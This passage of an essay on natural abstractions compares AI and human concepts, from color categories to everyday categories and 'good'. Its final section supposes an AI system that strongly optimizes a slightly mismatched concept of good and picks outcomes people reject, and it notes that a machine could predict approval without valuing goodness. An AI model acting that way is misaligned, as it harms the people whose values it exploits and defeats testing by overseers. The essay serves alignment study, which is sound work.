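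The essay argues that learners likewise arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar pressures and learn from similar data. Nearly all learners face pressure to compress, because computation uses energy. They may also share physical laws, a typical scale of about a meter and a second, senses, and human language. The essay predicts that aliens would discover arithmetic, and that they would also form concepts such as chairs and promises if they studied Earth or trained on human data. Color categories seem closer to the concept of a chair than to arithmetic, since they depend on senses and perhaps on language.

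Shared data may be enough to explain why today's AI systems agree. People chose what to photograph and write about, and they did so at a human scale, guided by human interests and using instruments suited to human senses. An image model and a text model that both learn about tomatoes are learning from two records of the same human activity. If that explains their agreement about red, we could not use the agreement to predict what concepts a machine would learn from, say, infrared measurements of distant planets. But human data also record patterns that people did not invent, such as that ripe tomatoes reflect mostly long wavelengths. These patterns are real even if human choices determine which ones a machine finds.

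Some commenters doubt that the two hypotheses differ. One describes the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible as aspects of the same phenomenon. Another argues that the important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal, and that the NAH would lose much of its interest if learners had to share more than these. The practical disagreement is then over how much learners must share to form the same concepts. Experiments could test this by changing one shared condition at a time.

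| What changes | If human color categories are natural | If they are only convergent | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Capable learners still find the familiar focal colors | Focal colors change with the sensors | Witzel and colleagues' calculation suggests stable focal colors, but nothing learned them |
| Task | General-purpose learners keep the same categories | Categories depend on the task | Akbarinia's networks varied with their tasks, but each task was narrow |
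| Scenery | Categories move little | Categories follow the common or useful colors | Twomey and colleagues link naming to need, but they inferred the need from focal colors |
| Access to human text | Agreement survives without it | Agreement falls | Agents without text match people less well, but they are also far less capable |

Current machines' agreement with people cannot show which hypothesis is right, because both predict it. The convergent hypothesis may also be impossible to test unless its supporters say in advance which pressures matter. Otherwise, they can attribute any agreement to shared pressures and any disagreement to different ones.

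### From colors to other concepts

Color is unusually easy to study, since three numbers describe a plain patch and anyone with normal vision can look at it. But agreement may be unusually hard to find, because colors shade into one another and many possible borders work about equally well. Hardly any animals fall between dogs and cats, so a machine's odd border for green is little reason to expect it to misunderstand "dog".

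In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people on 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories, such as furniture and birds. They sorted each model's embeddings into groups with k-means and scored how well the groups matched human categories, from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The average score was about 0.45 for the initial embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, so larger models did not necessarily match human categories better.

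The models matched human judgments much less closely on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, and for most models the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. In color naming, languages are most alike in their best examples of each color, so the models may be missing an important part of human categories. But the test is indirect, because the distance between "robin" and "bird" also reflects how people use the two words. A model that does badly on this measure might still rank birds sensibly if asked.

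Shani and colleagues also scored how well categories compress information:

L = I(X;C) + β × D

Here I(X;C) is the information a category carries about which item it contains, D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the center of its category, and β is the weight given to D. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep extra detail that helps them reason flexibly.

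This result need not contradict the finding that human color naming is nearly optimal, because the two studies measure different things. In the color model, accuracy depends on which colors people find similar. Here D depends on distances between embeddings, and k-means chooses its groups to make those squared distances small. The human categories were not chosen this way, so their worse scores are weak evidence that people compress less efficiently. A category can only be efficient relative to some measure of similarity, and there is no equivalent of CIELAB outside perception.

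Models and people can agree less about color when they match colors with emotions or impressions. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) compared models with Japanese participants. The newer models captured the link between red and spicy food, but performance was relatively low for emotions and for impressions such as "old-fashioned". Current models may do better, but these associations are less closely tied to the colors of particular things, so there is less evidence in the world for correcting a mistake.

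"Good" is even less like color. Nobody has a set of coordinates in which the distance between two actions matches their moral difference, and people who agree about most cases can disagree strongly about important ones. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, some people believe that training gave Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, a fairly general and possibly natural concept of good. If the concept is natural, other capable systems trained on human data should form a similar one, but if it is only convergent, it may depend on training details that could easily change.

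One commenter on the essay argues that human morality evolved in social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so human cultures would share it but intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might not. Another replies that instincts are not concepts, since people understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic. A third, who is sympathetic to the NAH, guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction in general but allows that it could be one for a machine that has to predict people. It would then resemble English color naming, a real pattern in human behavior that is useful for a machine to learn. But a machine could use the concept to predict what people will approve of without having goodness as a goal.

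### When a system optimizes for a concept

Two concepts can agree on nearly every ordinary case and still disagree on the case a system finds when it searches for the best fit to one of them. Suppose a machine's idea of a good outcome differs from ours in one case out of 1,000. A tester who checks ten random cases has only about a 1% chance of finding a disagreement. A system that searches 10,000 cases for the best outcome will find about ten disagreements. If the machine rates one of these above every other case, the system will choose it.

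Image classifiers recognize apples in ordinary photographs, but *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence, while people still see an apple. Fort and colleagues reduced this problem by showing networks each image at several resolutions and requiring consistent answers. The changes needed to fool these networks made sense to people. For example, the image altered to turn an elephant into a dinosaur gave it green skin and spikes. The agreement became more robust, but only because the researchers had added a constraint. The essay warns that an AI's concept of good may be like the ordinary classifier's concept of an apple, and that strong optimization would exploit the difference between that concept and ours.

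Plain colors are much safer in this respect because there are few enough to check them all. Standard sRGB has about 16.8 million codes (256 × 256 × 256), so a researcher could have a machine name every one and look for strange regions in the results. Nobody can list every possible action or outcome. Even complete agreement about colors would therefore give little assurance about how a machine would apply its concept of good in cases that nobody has thought to check.
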